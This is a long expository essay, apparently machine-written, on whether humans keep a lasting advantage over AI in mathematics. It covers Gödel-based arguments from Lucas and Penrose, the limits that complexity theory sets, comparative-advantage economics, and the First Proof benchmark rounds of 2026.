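# Whether humans have a lasting advantage over machines in mathematics, and what would count as evidence

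## What would a stable human advantage in mathematics be?

Until recently, only people did research in mathematics. Computers calculated, ran through long lists of cases and checked arguments, while people chose the questions and found the ideas. That division of labour broke down in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who concluded that people are "forevermore dethroned" as the main provers of theorems. Many mathematicians still believe that people have an advantage that better machines will not remove, and they usually say it lies in creativity, rationality or communication.

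The argument is older than the electronic computer. In August 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". *How AI Will Change Everything And Why You Can’t Ignore It* (Leogrande, 2023) counts this among the first remarks of its kind. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines surprised him all the time. According to the mathematician Reuben Hersh, whom the prediction "enraged", the logician Paul Cohen predicted in the 1970s that computers would one day replace mathematicians (quoted in Harris, 2021, *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*). Cohen named no date, so his prediction cannot be proved wrong. It is often similarly hard to say what would count against claims that humans have a lasting advantage.

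### The work and the machines

Proving theorems is the best-known part of a mathematician's job, but mathematicians also define objects (a prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself) and guess what may be true of them (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a conjecture of 1742). They build theories by inventing definitions and general frameworks that organise many results. They choose which problems deserve years of effort, check one another's arguments, and explain them to colleagues and students. The mathematical physicist Ruelle (2013), in *Post-human mathematics*, summarised all this as a succession of guesses and routine verifications, with theoretical ideas guiding the guesses.

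For most of the history of mathematics, these activities went together. Whoever solved a hard problem had usually invented a technique, trained students in it and written something others could learn from, so mathematicians could use proofs as a proxy for everything else they valued. Tao (2026), a Fields medalist, argues in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI separates these activities. He divides even problem solving into stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting the community to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. A machine may be far ahead at one stage and poor at the next, so "better at mathematics" is too broad a claim to test.

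Verification has changed most. An ordinary proof is prose with gaps that an expert reader can fill, while a formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check. The most widely used of these languages is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that programs are correct. Formal proofs are long, and the ratio of their length to that of the human version is called the de Bruijn factor, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. One reader replied with factors of around 1,000 for some theorems about Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Teams of volunteers used to write formal proofs by hand, but Fortnow notes that AI now writes the code.

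A successful check in Lean establishes that the conclusion follows from the definitions as somebody typed them. It does not establish that they typed what they meant, and a wrongly coded statement is more likely to cause trouble than a bug in Lean itself. The check also does not establish that the theorem is worth having. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

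The AI systems in this dispute are mostly language models, programs trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a passage, then trained further to reason through problems. Their output can be fluent but wrong. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, contrasts them with proof assistants such as Lean, which check each step against logical rules, whereas most language models keep no checkable record of where an argument stands. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and revising its own attempts. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, for example, drafts a solution, checks it and rewrites it. An agent that can also run Lean gets an error message for every faulty step and can keep trying until no errors remain.

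### Five claims

In spring 2026, mathematicians and AI researchers met at Stanford University. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) reported a rough consensus that defining the right concepts, understanding why a proof works and deciding which questions matter "remain human". This could mean that machines cannot do these tasks, that machines currently do them worse than people, or that these tasks belong to people regardless of who does them better. At least five different claims are called a human advantage, and they need different evidence.

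The boldest claim is that some mathematical act is impossible for any machine, however powerful. Its defenders have often appealed to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. One clear case of a machine performing the act would refute the claim, if its defenders had named the act in advance. Machine failures do little to confirm it. Ruelle compared the belief to vitalism, the old doctrine that living matter contains a special force. The chemist Berzelius thought organic compounds needed such a force, and nobody had made one from inorganic materials until Wöhler synthesised urea in 1828. The analogy does not prove that every barrier of this kind will fall, but it does show that a lack of examples is weak evidence when the technology is young.

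A more modest claim is that people have an absolute advantage, meaning they are better at some task in practice. Whether this is true depends on the exact terms. Tao writes the corresponding claim about AI as a template with blanks: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some tasks in some fields at some success rate and level of quality. To test a claimed human advantage, one fills in the blanks and gives both sides the task on those terms. The claim is contradicted if the machine does at least as well.

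A result can look firmer than it is when part of the comparison is left unspecified. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, a *Nature* news story by Castelvecchi (2026), covered First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. The best system solved six. By Tao's account, the four systems together solved seven, for tens to hundreds of dollars a problem. But the mathematicians who contributed the problems already knew the solutions, so the human score was ten before the test began. The test didn't measure how a contributor would have done on the other nine problems, many of them in distant fields.

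People may also have a comparative advantage in a task, meaning that they give up less other work than a machine does when they take it on, even if they are worse at every task. Measurements of both parties' rates of work would refute this for a particular task if they showed that the machine gives up less. But people must have a comparative advantage in at least one task unless the ratio of their rate to the machine's is exactly the same for every task.

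Joint advantage is what a person adds when a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) holds that at least some humans "can still add value on top of AI". In *The Dialectical Theorem*, Koberda and Kontorovich (2026) call the denial of this the Solved Axiom, which says that any problem a human with AI can solve, AI can solve alone. Neither of them believes it, but they grant it to ask whether society would still want human experts, and they argue that it would. The test for joint advantage is to give the same problems and the same machine time to teams and to unaided machines. If the teams do no better, there is no joint advantage in that kind of work. The test should record the machine time used as well as the problems solved, because a person who cannot help the machine solve more problems may still save it a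 week of fruitless search.

Last, some hold that mathematics counts as mathematics only if humans do it. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, calls it "by definition a human practice". Nothing a machine achieves could contradict that definition, but the way mathematicians use the word could count against it, if they cited, taught and built on results that no person had found or understood, and called them mathematics without hesitation.

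### What "stable" adds

An advantage is stable if it persists as models, training and computing power improve. A lead that lasts only two or three generations of models is not stable, but it can be hard to tell the difference while it lasts. In chess, for example, a human working with a program, a pairing that players called a centaur, could for a while beat both the best humans and the best programs. Then the programs improved, until players tended to do worse when they departed from the computer's top suggestion.

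In *Centaur Math*, posted on the blog Computational Complexity in August 2026, Fortnow places mathematics in its own centaur period, in which humans and AI can each prove things the other cannot and are strongest together. The period would end with what Fortnow calls "Math AGI" (artificial general intelligence), when, with rare exceptions, no human could solve a problem that AI could not. Fortnow thinks mathematics may never fully reach that point.

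Others agree that humans have an edge now but expect it to disappear. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* grants that AI has not yet developed conceptually new theories, but its two authors are confident that it will, probably "sooner rather than later". The essay therefore does not support a lasting human edge, though its description of what machines lack would fit in an essay defending one. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then left temporarily to work for Google DeepMind, went further in the medal lecture. Freiberger and Thomas (2026), in *ICM 2026*, report that Tsimerman suggested AI will become superhuman within a few years, at conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs.

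A single test score cannot show whether a human advantage is stable or temporary. That requires a series of tests that vary the generation of the model and the computing power it may use on each problem. If ten times the computing power closes the gap, the advantage depended on how much computing power the model was given. If the gap narrows with each new model, it will probably close, though progress may level off first. A gap that stays the same over several generations, while the same models improve at neighbouring tasks, would suggest a stable advantage.

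Even that pattern could end with the next model, so the case for a stable advantage also needs a reason why better models would not overcome it. Ruelle doubted that human biology supplies one. The best sprinters finish close together, which suggests that they are near a limit of the human body. The greatest mathematicians are not so closely matched. Ruelle guessed that a Riemann or a Grothendieck contributed as much as ten to a hundred members of a good academy of sciences, and he found great mathematicians very unlike one another. If human performance shows no ceiling, it is hard to argue that machines must stop at or below the human level. The numbers are one mathematician's impression, and the argument allows that people may improve too, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a ceiling for machines.

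### A comparative advantage that pays nothing

Comparative advantage is the easiest of the five claims to establish and the easiest to overrate. Suppose a machine can produce 100 proofs or 10 expositions (readable accounts of proofs) in a day, while a person can produce one proof or half an exposition.

| | Proofs in a day | Expositions in a day | What one exposition costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 | 10 proofs |
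| Person | 1 | ½ | 2 proofs |

The machine is 100 times as productive as the person at proofs and 20 times as productive at expositions. Writing one exposition takes the machine as long as finding ten proofs, but takes the person only as long as finding two. So the person has the comparative advantage in exposition.

Suppose a research institute wants ten expositions by tonight. If the machine works alone, it spends the whole day on them and proves nothing. If the person writes half of one, the machine needs only 95% of its day for the rest, and it finds five proofs in the time left over. If the person spent the day on proofs instead, the institute would gain only one. The economist David Ricardo applied this reasoning to trade between countries, and people often cite it as a reason why AI cannot put everyone out of work.

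The person writes half an exposition in a day, and the machine does the same in a twentieth of a day. If the two products are equally good, the institute would pay the person at most the price of a twentieth of a machine-day. That is $50 a day when machine time costs $1,000 a day, and $1 when it costs $20. The ratios in the table don't change with the price, so the person keeps the comparative advantage but can no longer earn a living from it.

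Adding machines also shrinks the person's share of the output. Suppose a proof is useful only once somebody has explained it. One machine that divides its time well between proving and explaining produces about 9.1 explained proofs a day, and the person's help raises this to about 9.5. A thousand machines produce about 9,091 a day, and the person still adds just under half of one. Leaving all the exposition to the person would make no sense, because the machines would produce 100,000 proofs a day and the person would explain only half of one.

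Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derives the general result for an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Work that growth cannot do without ends up automated, whatever Ricardo's principle seems to recommend. In the simplest case, with one kind of worker, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + cH),

where Q is the amount of computing power, H the number of workers, c the computing power that it takes to replace one worker at the task where replacement costs most, and A the output from a unit of computing power. In the example c is one twentieth of a machine and A is about 9.1 explained proofs. Human work has turned into a fixed addition to a growing sum. Restrepo's workers do not starve: wages settle at A times c, on average above what people earned before such machines existed, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. But nothing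 in the principle itself keeps the wage above any particular level. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a forum post, makes the point with horses, which people still keep, in far smaller numbers than before the car.

The argument could hold if machines were scarce. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, defends the optimistic conclusion only for a world with limits on AI that do not apply to people, such as a cap on computing power or on the energy and land for data centres. If nobody could build another machine, even a twentieth of a machine-day would be precious. Readers might also want an exposition because a person wrote it. Human and machine expositions would then be different goods, and the table would no longer describe the choice. That preference would affect demand but give people no advantage in skill.

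### Creativity, rationality and communication

The three supposed edges need definitions that apply to people and machines alike. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2017), in *The “Artificial Mathematician” Objection*, show how to define understanding this way, though the word is equally hard to pin down. On their account, to understand a piece of mathematics is to have the abilities that mathematical practice considers appropriate and valuable for it. They note that job interviewers judge mathematicians by their answers to questions, without observing their mental states. This is their reply to the objection that abilities are only a symptom of understanding, and that understanding itself is a mental state. The definition leaves open whether machines have experiences, but it is enough for comparing performance.

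On this pattern, creativity is the ability to produce conjectures, definitions or methods that are new to the literature and that other mathematicians later use on other problems. A literature search can test for novelty, and counting uses over a fixed number of years can test for later use. In the meantime, experts who don't know whether a human or a machine produced the work can give it a provisional rating. The number of open problems solved would be a poor substitute for these tests. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) describes a kind of creativity it calls reflexive, which turns an existing practice into an object of study. Its main example is Turing's 1936 paper, whose originality lay in turning the routine of a clerk following a rulebook into the Turing machine, rather than in any theorem that followed.

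Rationality is the vaguest of the three words, and it covers two skills. One is judging what is true, which can be checked by counting whether about nine in ten of the statements that a mathematician or a system gives a 90% chance turn out to be correct. The other is using effort well, which can be tested by giving each party a list of problems and a fixed amount of time, then comparing which problems it attempts, when it gives up, and what it produces. It is harder to compare the value of what they produce. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) argues that choosing what to ask and what to define is a judgment of value, with no correct output to compute. If so, a test can measure only agreement with what the mathematical community later values, which means humans would be judging a contest between humans and machines.

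Communication is easier to measure because it affects people. Tao quotes the geometer William Thurston, who measured success by whether mathematicians' work helps people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". To test this directly, researchers could randomly give readers either a human's or a machine's exposition, without saying which. They could then ask the readers to reconstruct the argument, find a planted error and adapt the proof to a slightly different theorem, and compare the two groups' scores per hour spent.

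Comparing the texts themselves is easier. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) did this for 11 problems and found that the human papers gave significantly more attention to explaining methods, stating assumptions and limitations, and raising questions for later research. These are good signs, but they show what the writer included, which may differ from what a reader learns. Readers' own opinions are also an unreliable guide. Tao warns that AI can polish a proof until the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, which makes the text pleasant to read but difficult to learn from.

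## Do logic or complexity theory guarantee humans an edge?

People who believe that some part of mathematics is impossible for any machine usually cite a theorem of logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If the theorem implied this, the limit would hold however good AI became. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, gives a different reason to think that finding proofs will never be easy for machines.

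### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, precise enough for a computer to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, is that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved.

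Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, which turned statements about proofs into statements of arithmetic. For any such system S, he could then write an arithmetical statement, G(S), that is true exactly when S does not prove it. Suppose S proved G(S). S can reproduce any finite calculation, including the one that checks this proof, so it would also prove that G(S) is provable. But that is the negation of G(S), and a consistent system cannot prove both. So if S is consistent, it does not prove G(S), and G(S) is therefore true.

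This reasoning shows only that G(S) is true if S is consistent, and S can prove that conditional itself. If S could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(S), which no consistent S can do. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### Lucas's argument

The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from the first theorem that minds are not machines. Anyone can make the argument on their own behalf:

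1. Suppose a machine represents my mathematical ability, so that it can produce every arithmetical truth that I can.
2. The machine has a finite number of starting assumptions and types of operation. Somebody could therefore write it down as a formal system S, whose theorems are the statements the machine produces.
3. S is consistent and capable of simple arithmetic, so it cannot prove G(S).
4. I can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(S) is true.
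5. So I see a truth that the machine cannot prove. It does not represent my ability after all, and neither does any other machine.

Giving the machine G(S) as an extra axiom does not help, because the enlarged machine corresponds to a new system with its own unprovable truth. Programming the machine to keep adding such axioms forever does not help either, because a finite rule generates them and Gödel's construction applies to the resulting system.

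Lucas granted that a machine might outdo the human mind in nearly every respect, and he called the question it could not answer "niggling". He did not conclude that people are better mathematicians. Even if he was right, a machine could still be better than people at every problem mathematicians work on.

Step 2 is reasonable even for neural networks, which do not work by applying axioms. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that any machine that accepts a class of statements has a matching axiom system, though its rules may be as complicated as the machine itself. That complexity is a problem for step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows that if S is consistent, G(S) is true, but the machine can prove that conditional too. To go further than the machine, I have to know that S is consistent. Since S has to match my whole mathematical ability, it might be as complex as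 my brain, and I have no reason to think I could tell whether it is consistent.

Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege's formal theory of sets turned out to be contradictory. A contradictory system proves every statement, including its own Gödel statement, which is therefore false. If Gödel's method had existed before anyone noticed the contradiction, a logician who trusted Frege's system and followed Lucas's argument would have concluded that its Gödel statement was true.

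Lucas tried to shift the burden of proof to his opponents. In a 1996 talk quoted in Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge*, he demanded that anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind vouch for the machine's consistency. If they cannot, the model "fails at the first examination". But a machine can be consistent even if nobody can vouch for it. Lucas's opponents need only hold that some machine matches human ability, which they can do without knowing which machine. Lucas also suggested that people must assume their own consistency in order to think at all. They may have to, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes, they could still be inconsistent.

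Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and according to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Alan Turing had already seen giving up consistency as the obvious way round it. The theorem need not limit a machine that sometimes errs, as people do. Hilary Putnam similarly suggested to Lucas in conversation that people may be machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, whereas people reject most statements and drop a contradiction when they notice it.

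That reply covers only the contradictions people notice, and they might never notice one buried deep in their beliefs. Also, paraconsistent logics don't allow every statement to be inferred from a contradiction. Lucas added that the theorem would apply again to a machine that corrected its own errors. But I would then have to know that its corrections had removed every contradiction, which is the same difficulty as before.

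In 1967 Paul Benacerraf pointed out that I also need to understand S well enough to construct G(S). He thought the argument shows at most that either no formal system captures human arithmetic, or one does but no human can comprehend it. Lucas answered that colleagues and computers could help. They could help write out G(S), which is mechanical given a full description of S, but it is much less clear how they could assure me that S is consistent.

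Another critic, Whiteley, offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody would conclude that Lucas's mind is weaker than theirs.

### Penrose's versions

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in his book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He used a closely related theorem of Turing's about computations that never halt. In outline:

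1. Suppose mathematicians judge what is true by following some algorithm A.
2. They convince one another by steps that each of them can understand, so A cannot be hidden from them. They could know what it is and see that it is sound, meaning that it never endorses a falsehood.
3. Knowing that A is sound, they can construct a truth that A does not deliver.
4. So they do not follow A, or any other algorithm.

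Step 2 confuses proofs with the brain processes that produce them. Mathematicians can inspect every line of a proof, but not the process by which their brains find it or recognise it as correct. Similarly, a native speaker can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing how the brain detects the error. Penrose (1996), replying to his critics, admitted that an unknowable algorithm was logically possible but found it implausible. He doubted that natural selection would have produced an algorithm for advanced mathematics, because our remote ancestors had no use for such mathematics. He thought that selection had favoured a general capacity to understand, and that no computation could reproduce this capacity. But a general capacity could have been just as useful to our ancestors if it was computational, so the appeal to evolution does not favour either view.

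Penrose's next book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), contains a subtler argument, in which nobody has to inspect a system and find it sound. It runs roughly as follows, in a summary based on that of Chalmers:

1. Suppose a formal system F captures all the methods of proof available to me. For short, "I am F".
2. I know that my methods are sound. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F".
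3. On that assumption, I can therefore see that G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But if I am F, then F′ can prove whatever I can prove on that assumption. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever F may be.

Chalmers thought this argument avoided the obvious flaws in Lucas's, and blamed the contradiction on the premise "I know that my methods are sound". He showed that this premise leads to a contradiction even if the mind is not a machine. Take a sentence K that amounts to "I do not believe K", where believing means being completely certain. If I believed K, I would believe that I did not believe it. I would also be aware that I did, so I would be inconsistent. So if I am consistent, I do not believe K, which makes K true. Now suppose I am certain that I am consistent. Then I must conclude that K is true, so I believe it, which makes me inconsistent.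 Chalmers therefore rejected the premise that I can be certain of my own soundness, and left open the possibility that the mind is a machine.

Penrose replied that self-trust is safe if it covers only statements of the form "this computation never halts", and K is not one of those. He imagined a reasoner that asserts exactly the true statements of this form and consistently regards itself as reliable about them. This shows that self-trust need not be contradictory, but the imaginary reasoner is by construction not a computer, so the example leaves open whether people resemble it. A consistent machine cannot prove that it is reliable about all such statements, though it could have excellent evidence that it is. Penrose's argument requires mathematicians to have more than excellent evidence of their own reliability, and it is hard to see what would show that they do.

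Mathematicians' record does not suggest that their reasoning is free of error. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error in it until 1890. Penrose answered that such errors can be corrected, and that his argument concerns what mathematicians could establish in principle. He conceded that it might seem reasonable to regard actual mathematicians as computational even if the ideal they strive for is not, but he wondered how they could then come close to that ideal. Any comparison with machines, however, involves actual mathematicians, who make mistakes.

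In 1996, Penrose did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could produce "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" like that of the imaginary robot mathematician in *Shadows of the Mind*. Language models now do so every day. This does not affect his logical argument, but it counts against his view that such conversation needs something beyond computation.

*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians find these arguments unconvincing, although they disagree about what is wrong with them. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) questions the premise that a machine cannot establish its own consistency. It argues that the formula Gödel used to express consistency is stronger than consistency requires. It concludes that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can verify its own consistency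 in the sense the mathematician David Hilbert intended. If that is correct, knowledge of a system's consistency is not unique to humans.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about Diophantine equations, which are equations to be solved in whole numbers. If some machine T lists exactly the arithmetical statements that people could ever prove, and people prove only truths, then G(T) is true but missing from the list, so proving it is a problem no person could ever solve. If no such machine exists, then no machine matches the human mind.

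Gödel left both possibilities open. If T exists, the mind is a machine that cannot "understand completely its own functioning", a phrase quoted in *The Code of Mathematics* (2018). Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected the idea that some problems are absolutely unsolvable, and so thought the mind was more than a machine. Hilbert had also believed that people could solve every mathematical problem, declaring that "we must know, we will know", but nobody has proved this. If some problems are absolutely unsolvable, they give people no advantage, since people cannot solve them either.

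### The argument from computational difficulty

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case. Whether a statement has a proof is undecidable in the systems that mathematicians use as foundations. A computer can work through all possible proofs in order and will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one, but if a statement has none, the search never ends. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1929 that if an algorithm could always tell whether a statement has a proof, "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end".

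The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, turn this into an argument about AI:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the theory of computation accurately measures how difficult it is.
2. By that measure, provability is a very hard problem in a wide range of formal systems.
3. If a problem is that hard, no computer that people can build and use will be able to settle arbitrary cases of it.
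4. So AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

Limiting the length of the proof avoids undecidability. An algorithm can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most a million symbols by trying every string up to that length, but there are far too many strings to try in practice. In standard systems, deciding whether a statement has a proof within a given length is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a yes answer is quick to check given the right evidence, which here is the proof. "Quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, where the permitted length of the proof counts towards that size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a quick algorithm for any one of them would yield quick algorithms for every problem in the class.

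Bounded proof search is this hard because it includes satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true or false to its variables. If such an assignment exists, writing it down and checking it gives a short proof that it does. If none exists, a system that proves only truths has no such proof. So anyone who could quickly decide whether short proofs exist could quickly decide satisfiability. Most experts believe no quick algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

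Restricting the subject matter does not necessarily help either. Presburger arithmetic covers adding and comparing whole numbers but not multiplying them, and it is decidable. In 1974, however, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed that for every large enough n, any algorithm for it needs more than

2^(2^(cn))

steps on some statement of n symbols, where c is a fixed positive number. If c were a tenth, and 100 symbols were long enough for the result to apply, some statement of that length would take more than 2^1024 steps, a number with 309 digits.

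### Three test cases

Dean and Naibo test their argument against three successes by computers. The earliest concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations were enough to define it. Neither he nor Edward Huntington could answer. Decades later the mathematician Winker proved by hand that the answer would be yes if there were two expressions x and y for which "x or y" equals x. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found them in a 13-line derivation. The successful run took eight days and followed weeks of failed attempts with other settings.

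Another case is a colouring problem for which Ronald Graham offered $100 in the 1980s. If every whole number is coloured red or blue, must there be three numbers of the same colour with a² + b² = c²? In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues translated the question into satisfiability problems and gave them to a specialised program. It found a colouring that avoids such triples for the numbers up to 7,824 and showed that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825, so the answer is yes. The proof takes up more than 200 terabytes, and finding it took over four years of processor time across 800 cores.

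In the most recent case, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a language model to search for large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions in each dimension, chosen so that no three points lie on a line, including lines that wrap round the edges. The model wrote short programs for building such sets, and the system kept the best programs and prompted the model to write new ones based on them. After about 2.5 million rounds, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496.

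Dean and Naibo describe all three as refined brute force, in which a computer generates candidates and tests them without using much knowledge of the subject. In each case a finite object, such as a derivation or a set of points, could settle the question. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is equivalent to the claim that every whole number has a certain checkable property. A search could refute it by finding an exception, but checking numbers one at a time could not prove it. Dean and Naibo knew of no famous open problem that computers had solved, and thought the first such solution might still be a long way off.

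Less than two years later, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (May 2026) called the solution of a problem posed by Paul Erdős the first case of AI solving a famous open problem without human intervention beyond training it and giving it the problem.

Logic had never ruled this out. Dean and Naibo themselves observe that any provable statement has a finite proof, even if the statement concerns infinitely many numbers. The description of AI as brute force has held up less well. Dean and Naibo had listed borrowing ideas from seemingly unrelated fields as one way that people, unlike brute-force programs, solve old problems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* predicts more successes in which AI does much the same, by revealing "unexpected connections".

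### Why the limits bind people too

Even if the argument from difficulty were sound, it would give people no advantage. Dean and Naibo hold that open questions will remain hard for computers for essentially the same reason that they are hard for humans. No algorithm can decide provability in every case, so if a computer could simulate a mathematician's brain, however slowly, the mathematician could not do it either. Insight would also not be enough to prove the hardest statements of Presburger arithmetic. Fischer and Rabin showed that in any axiom system for it whose axioms are quick to recognise, some true statements have no proof short enough for anyone to write down. People could escape the general limits on algorithms only if their brains computed something machines cannot, and Lucas and Penrose failed to establish this.

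The theorems also concern the worst case, but mathematicians do not choose their problems at random, and special cases can be much easier than the general problem. For instance, numbers of the form 2^m − 1 have their own primality test, which is faster than the general methods. The larger formula in the colouring problem had 3,745 variables, and so more than 10^1,100 possible assignments, yet the program settled it. People have proved many theorems even though provability is undecidable, so undecidability cannot prevent a machine from proving the same ones.

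Dean and Naibo take this objection seriously. They call for a theory of "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to the statements that mathematicians are likely to formulate or find important. Rabin drew attention to the problem in 1974, but Dean and Naibo knew of no systematic attempt to solve it. Without such a theory, the only way to find out whether people or machines are better at proving those statements is to compare their results.

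### What could revive the claim

Restoring a human advantage in principle would require evidence that brains do something no computer can simulate. Penrose hoped to find it in a future theory that unites quantum and classical physics. He accepted that no direct experiment could show that nature is non-computable, so physicists would have to confirm the theory through its other predictions and prove mathematically that it is non-computable. Their tests of Newton's theory in other respects similarly led them to view classical objects as deterministic. Biologists would then have to find the non-computable process in the brain and show that mathematical reasoning depends on it.

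Behaviour could supply indirect evidence. Researchers could ask people and machines whether particular programs ever halt, choosing programs that no known method settles, and score the answers as proofs are found. A short list of correct answers would be weak evidence, because a computer could store it. But if people stayed ahead as the list grew, against steadily better models with more computing power, a non-computable process in the brain would become a serious explanation.

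Even that would not limit the advantage to humans, since engineers might learn to build devices that use the same process. Lucas allowed for something like this in 1961, writing that if people ever built a system complex enough to answer the Gödel question, they would have created a mind, and it would no longer be "a machine within the meaning of the act".

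## How do machines now compare with mathematicians at solving problems?

No theorem settles whether humans or machines are better at proving things, so the comparison has to rest on results. Some come from controlled tests, whose organisers choose the problems in advance and report every outcome. Others are announcements, mostly by AI companies, that a model has solved a previously unsolved problem. The announced results are usually more impressive, but the companies choose which results to announce.

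### Research questions with unpublished answers

If the solution to a problem is online, a language model may have been trained on it. First Proof, a test that eleven mathematicians started in late 2025, avoids this because its contributors keep their solutions unpublished until the test is over. The group encrypted its solutions, posted ten questions on 5 February 2026 and planned to release the answers eight days later, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule*. Most of the questions were lemmas, or intermediate steps in a longer proof, and no solution was longer than about five pages. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced the questions, says they test only the last and best-specified stage of research, when somebody has already found the question and a framework for answering it.

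The best public models had solved two of the ten problems in preliminary tests. OpenAI then tried an unreleased model that was still in training. It solved two at the start and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) counts at least five of the proofs as probably correct and withdraws the company's earlier judgement that problem 2 had also been solved.

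The rules barred human help, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, but OpenAI's researchers gave some. They sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. They kept no clear record of these exchanges. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that the AI entrants together seemed to have solved as many as eight of the ten problems at least partly, but nobody formally graded the answers.

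For the next round, which ended in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports their tests of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, split a problem into steps and check the work. Each system received ten new questions and had 24 hours to answer them without human help. Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least two read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. A solution with either of the top two ratings passed.

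Castelvecchi reported the result as a win for humans and counted six problems solved by the best system, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives "six or seven". The choice of questions favoured the humans because the contributors already had proofs and had tried their questions on several public models beforehand, for up to half an hour each. Those models had solved none of the final ten.

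The time people had spent on a problem did not reliably predict how well machines would do on it. A question about a heat equation with random noise had taken its three contributors four to five weeks, but one system solved it with a different method that impressed the referees. A geometry question had taken Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work, and no system made substantial progress on it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature.

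In October the organisers accepted questions with human solutions of up to twelve pages and deducted points for wrong answers, so leaving a question blank scored better than giving a false proof. First Proof (2026) reported nine correct answers for ProofCouncil, the harness that had also come top in June, and seven for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own. Every question was solved by at least one system. Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888.

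| Round | Longest human solution | Who ran the systems | Best system | Solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 5 pages | Entrants | At least 5, by OpenAI's own count | Up to 8, some only partly |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | Organisers | 6 or 7 | 7 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | Organisers | 9 | 10 |

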